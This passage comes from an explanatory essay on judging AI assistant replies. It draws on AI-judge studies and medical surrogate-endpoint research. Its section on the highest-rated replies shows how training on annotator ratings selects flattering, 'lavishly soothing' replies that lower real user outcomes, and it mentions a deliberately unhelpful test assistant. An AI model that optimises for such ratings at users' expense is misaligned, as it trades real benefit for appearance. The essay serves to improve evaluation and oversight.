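AI judges also agree more on rankings of systems than on single replies. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges compared replies from nine systems that people had already voted on. The judges' median agreement with individual votes was 0.217, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their median rank correlation with people's ordering of the systems was 0.667. In *ComplexIF* (2026), two AI judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.981, but their agreement beyond chance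 on single items was 0.638. Both results compare judgments with other judgments rather than with conversation outcomes, but they show that a judge's good ranking of models doesn't guarantee good judgments of single replies.

Even the ranking of models depends on which models it includes. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found much higher agreement among three systems of clearly different quality than among six that included several similar ones. Developers mostly need to compare similar systems, such as this month's version of a model and last month's.

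Averaging also doesn't remove a bias towards one model's style. In Schultzberg's example, a new version gives good answers 2 percentage points more often than the old one, but an AI judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version. The gain then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test cases makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

Li and colleagues got a worse result with their basic score, which came from a classifier that predicted whether a user would return within six hours. In one group of experiments, it ranked the models in the wrong order in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability. Their full method, which also used each model's capability tier, had an F1 score of 81.1 in the next eight experiments, compared with 34.3 for the classifier alone. But among models of the same tier, the scores were 66.7 and 63.0,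 a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from knowing the model's tier, which doesn't help in choosing between two replies from the same model.

### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers often can't wait years to see who dies, so they measure something they can observe sooner, called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for heart disease. A rating of a single reply has the same role when a developer uses it in place of how the conversation turns out.

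Surrogates have misled doctors. People with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress the irregular beats. In a trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes this as a surrogate paradox, in which the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

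Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test that finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate must also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. Later researchers usually state the criteria as four conditions, as in *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*. With a choice of reply as the treatment and the user's own rating as the surrogate, they are:

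1. The choice of reply affects the outcome.
2. The choice of reply affects the rating.
3. Users who give different ratings tend to have different outcomes.
4. Among users who give the same rating, the outcome doesn't depend on which reply they received.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. It requires that two students who both give five stars, one to the soothing reply and one to the hard question, be equally likely to tell their parents. The condition clearly failed in the RLHS experiment, where shoppers gave the two chatbots almost the same immediate rating but ended up much better off with one of them.

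An annotator rates the reply, not the user, so a reply has the same rating for everyone who receives it. For annotator ratings, the last condition therefore requires any two replies with the same rating to lead to equally good outcomes. Hardly any rating could meet that standard exactly. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

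Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a rating that works for choosing between explanations of a statistics problem may not work for choosing what to say to a student who can't sleep.

Medical statisticians now check separately whether the surrogate predicts how individual patients do and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in breast cancer where the two results differed widely. Patients whose tumours had disappeared after drug treatment later had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of other patients. Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients,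 a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variance in its effect on those events.

One reason is confounding, since patients with less dangerous cancers do better on both measures. Treatments can also affect survival in other ways, such as through side effects. Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason may be that doctors react to the surrogate. If a tumour remains, they treat the patient more aggressively, which can make up for a weaker first drug. Similarly, if the student is still upset after the first reply, an assistant might try something better in its next message, and the two first replies would then lead to the same outcome.

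A surrogate can also stop working when later treatment changes. In advanced bowel cancer, treatments' effects on the time before the disease got worse once explained 98% of the variance in their effects on survival. In a later analysis, after more drugs had become available for patients whose disease had got worse, the figure was 46%. Similarly, a developer's ratings could stop predicting how conversations turn out if it replaces the model that writes the later messages.

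Schultzberg applied this kind of check to 183 headline changes that the website Upworthy had tested on its readers. An AI judge scored how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get. Changes in that score explained about 2% of the variance in changes in clicks, even though both measurements were fairly precise. The weak result isn't surprising, since the judge scored clarity and the experiments counted clicks. But a developer who asks annotators for the "better" reply and hopes for healthier users may have a similar mismatch between what is rated and what is wanted.

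### When the highest-rated replies are the worst choice

A rating can mislead even without confounding. Suppose an assistant could send the student three kinds of reply, and annotators rate them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Rating (1–7) | Conversations that end well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| Sound | 60% | 4 | 60% |
| Lavishly soothing | 10% | 6 | 35% |

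If the assistant sends replies at random in these proportions, 48.5% of conversations end well. The rating has a correlation of 0.14 with outcomes and 0.49 with *Q*, the expected outcome of each reply. Annotators correctly rank two replies of different kinds 78% of the time. This rating is excellent by the standards of the studies on therapists and campaign messages.

But an assistant that always sends the top-rated kind of reply lowers the success rate to 35%. The size of the drop depends on how strongly the developer selects for high ratings. For example, the assistant could draft several replies at random and send the highest-rated one.

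| Replies drafted | Conversations that end well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5% |
| 2 | 52.6% |
| 10 | 43.7% |
| 50 | 35.1% |

Choosing the higher-rated of two replies helps because it mostly removes careless ones, but the highest-rated of 50 is almost always extremely soothing. Training on the rating resembles choosing the highest-rated of a very large number of drafts, so an experiment that compared random pairs before training would have supported using a rating that later did harm.

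### Asking for forecasts and scoring them

A rating form should make clear whether annotators are judging quality or forecasting an outcome. Quality questions can cover accuracy or clarity, but the developer shouldn't present the answers as evidence that users benefit. Forecast questions should specify the outcome and the date, since questions about specific effects seem to work better than questions about the message. An annotator could estimate the probability that the student tells her parents within a week if the assistant sends the soothing reply, and the probability if it asks the question instead. The difference between the two estimates is the forecast to use when choosing a reply.

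The developer can score each probability once the outcome is known, but only for the reply the user received. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who forecast a 70% chance that the student would tell her parents scores 0.09 if she does and 0.49 if she doesn't.

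These scores mean little without a baseline. If the replies lead to success 45% and 55% of the time, a forecaster who knows these rates averages 0.2475, while one who always predicts 50% averages 0.25. The gap is tiny because one reply changes the outcome so little. Developers should therefore compare forecasters on the same large set of conversations.

Annotators also need to learn how their forecasts turned out, and averages over many conversations are more useful for this than single outcomes. If a reply succeeds 55% of the time, an annotator who hears about one of the failures might wrongly conclude that the reply was a mistake. Better feedback would be, for example, that gentle questions did better than reassurance by 4 points over several hundred conversations. Such feedback may not improve forecasts, so a developer could give it to a random half of its annotators and test everyone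 on new pairs.

Averaging several annotators' probabilities is a cheaper improvement. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the annotators' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose the true chance is 55% and three annotators say 40%, 60% and 80%. Their squared errors average 0.029, but their mean forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.0025. As with majority votes, averaging does little about an error that all the annotators share. Developers should therefore look for annotators who make different mistakes, perhaps by mixing clinicians with people who have been in the user's position, and collect each forecast before the annotators talk to one another.

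### Checking again after training

Since training favours replies that annotators overrate, a developer should test the rating again with replies from the trained model, but doesn't need to repeat the whole experiment each time. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a cheaper routine for AI judges. They collect expensive, trusted labels for a small sample of replies, learn how to predict those labels from the judge's scores, and use the predictions for the rest. For every new version of the assistant, they collect another small sample and check whether the predictions are still accurate. With trusted labels for 5% of prompts, the method ranked pairs of assistants correctly 99% of the time. Using the check, they also detected that the predictions overrated a deliberately unhelpful assistant. But the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the study tested the routine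 and not whether scores from the judge or GPT-5 predict what happens to users.

Once a developer trusts a rating enough to launch highly rated changes without an experiment, the developer no longer measures the outcomes of those changes. If the rating later stops predicting outcomes, the remaining experiments may not reveal this. Schultzberg therefore proposes still running experiments on a random share of the highly rated changes.

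### Harms too rare or too grave to randomise

Some replies can't go into such an experiment. If a grave harm follows one reply in 1 of 10,000 conversations and another in 2 of 10,000, telling them apart would take about 235,000 conversations per reply. And a developer that already suspects one of them is dangerous can't ethically send it to people to find out. Similarly, doctors may randomise patients in a medical trial only while experts are unsure which treatment is better.

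Experiments will therefore cover only replies that pass a safety review. They could show that annotators are good at choosing between two acceptable replies to the student, but not whether annotators can recognise the reply that pushes someone towards suicide.

For those cases developers have to rely on forecasts and simulation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that simulated users let researchers explore harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them, but that simulations become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal kinds of harm missing from the model's training data. Developers can also check whether forecasts predict milder warning signs in real users, such as rising distress. The warning sign is then a surrogate for the grave harm and can fail as the irregular heartbeats did.

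A weak forecast may still be worth acting on when the predicted harm is grave. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as sending a needlessly cautious reply, replacing flagged replies with cautious ones is worthwhile if doing so would prevent the harm in more than one of every 1,000 flagged cases. The developer also needs to measure how much harm the cautious replies do, because a distressed user who receives only a helpline number may close the window. Users leaving in this way is common enough to test, unlike the grave harm.
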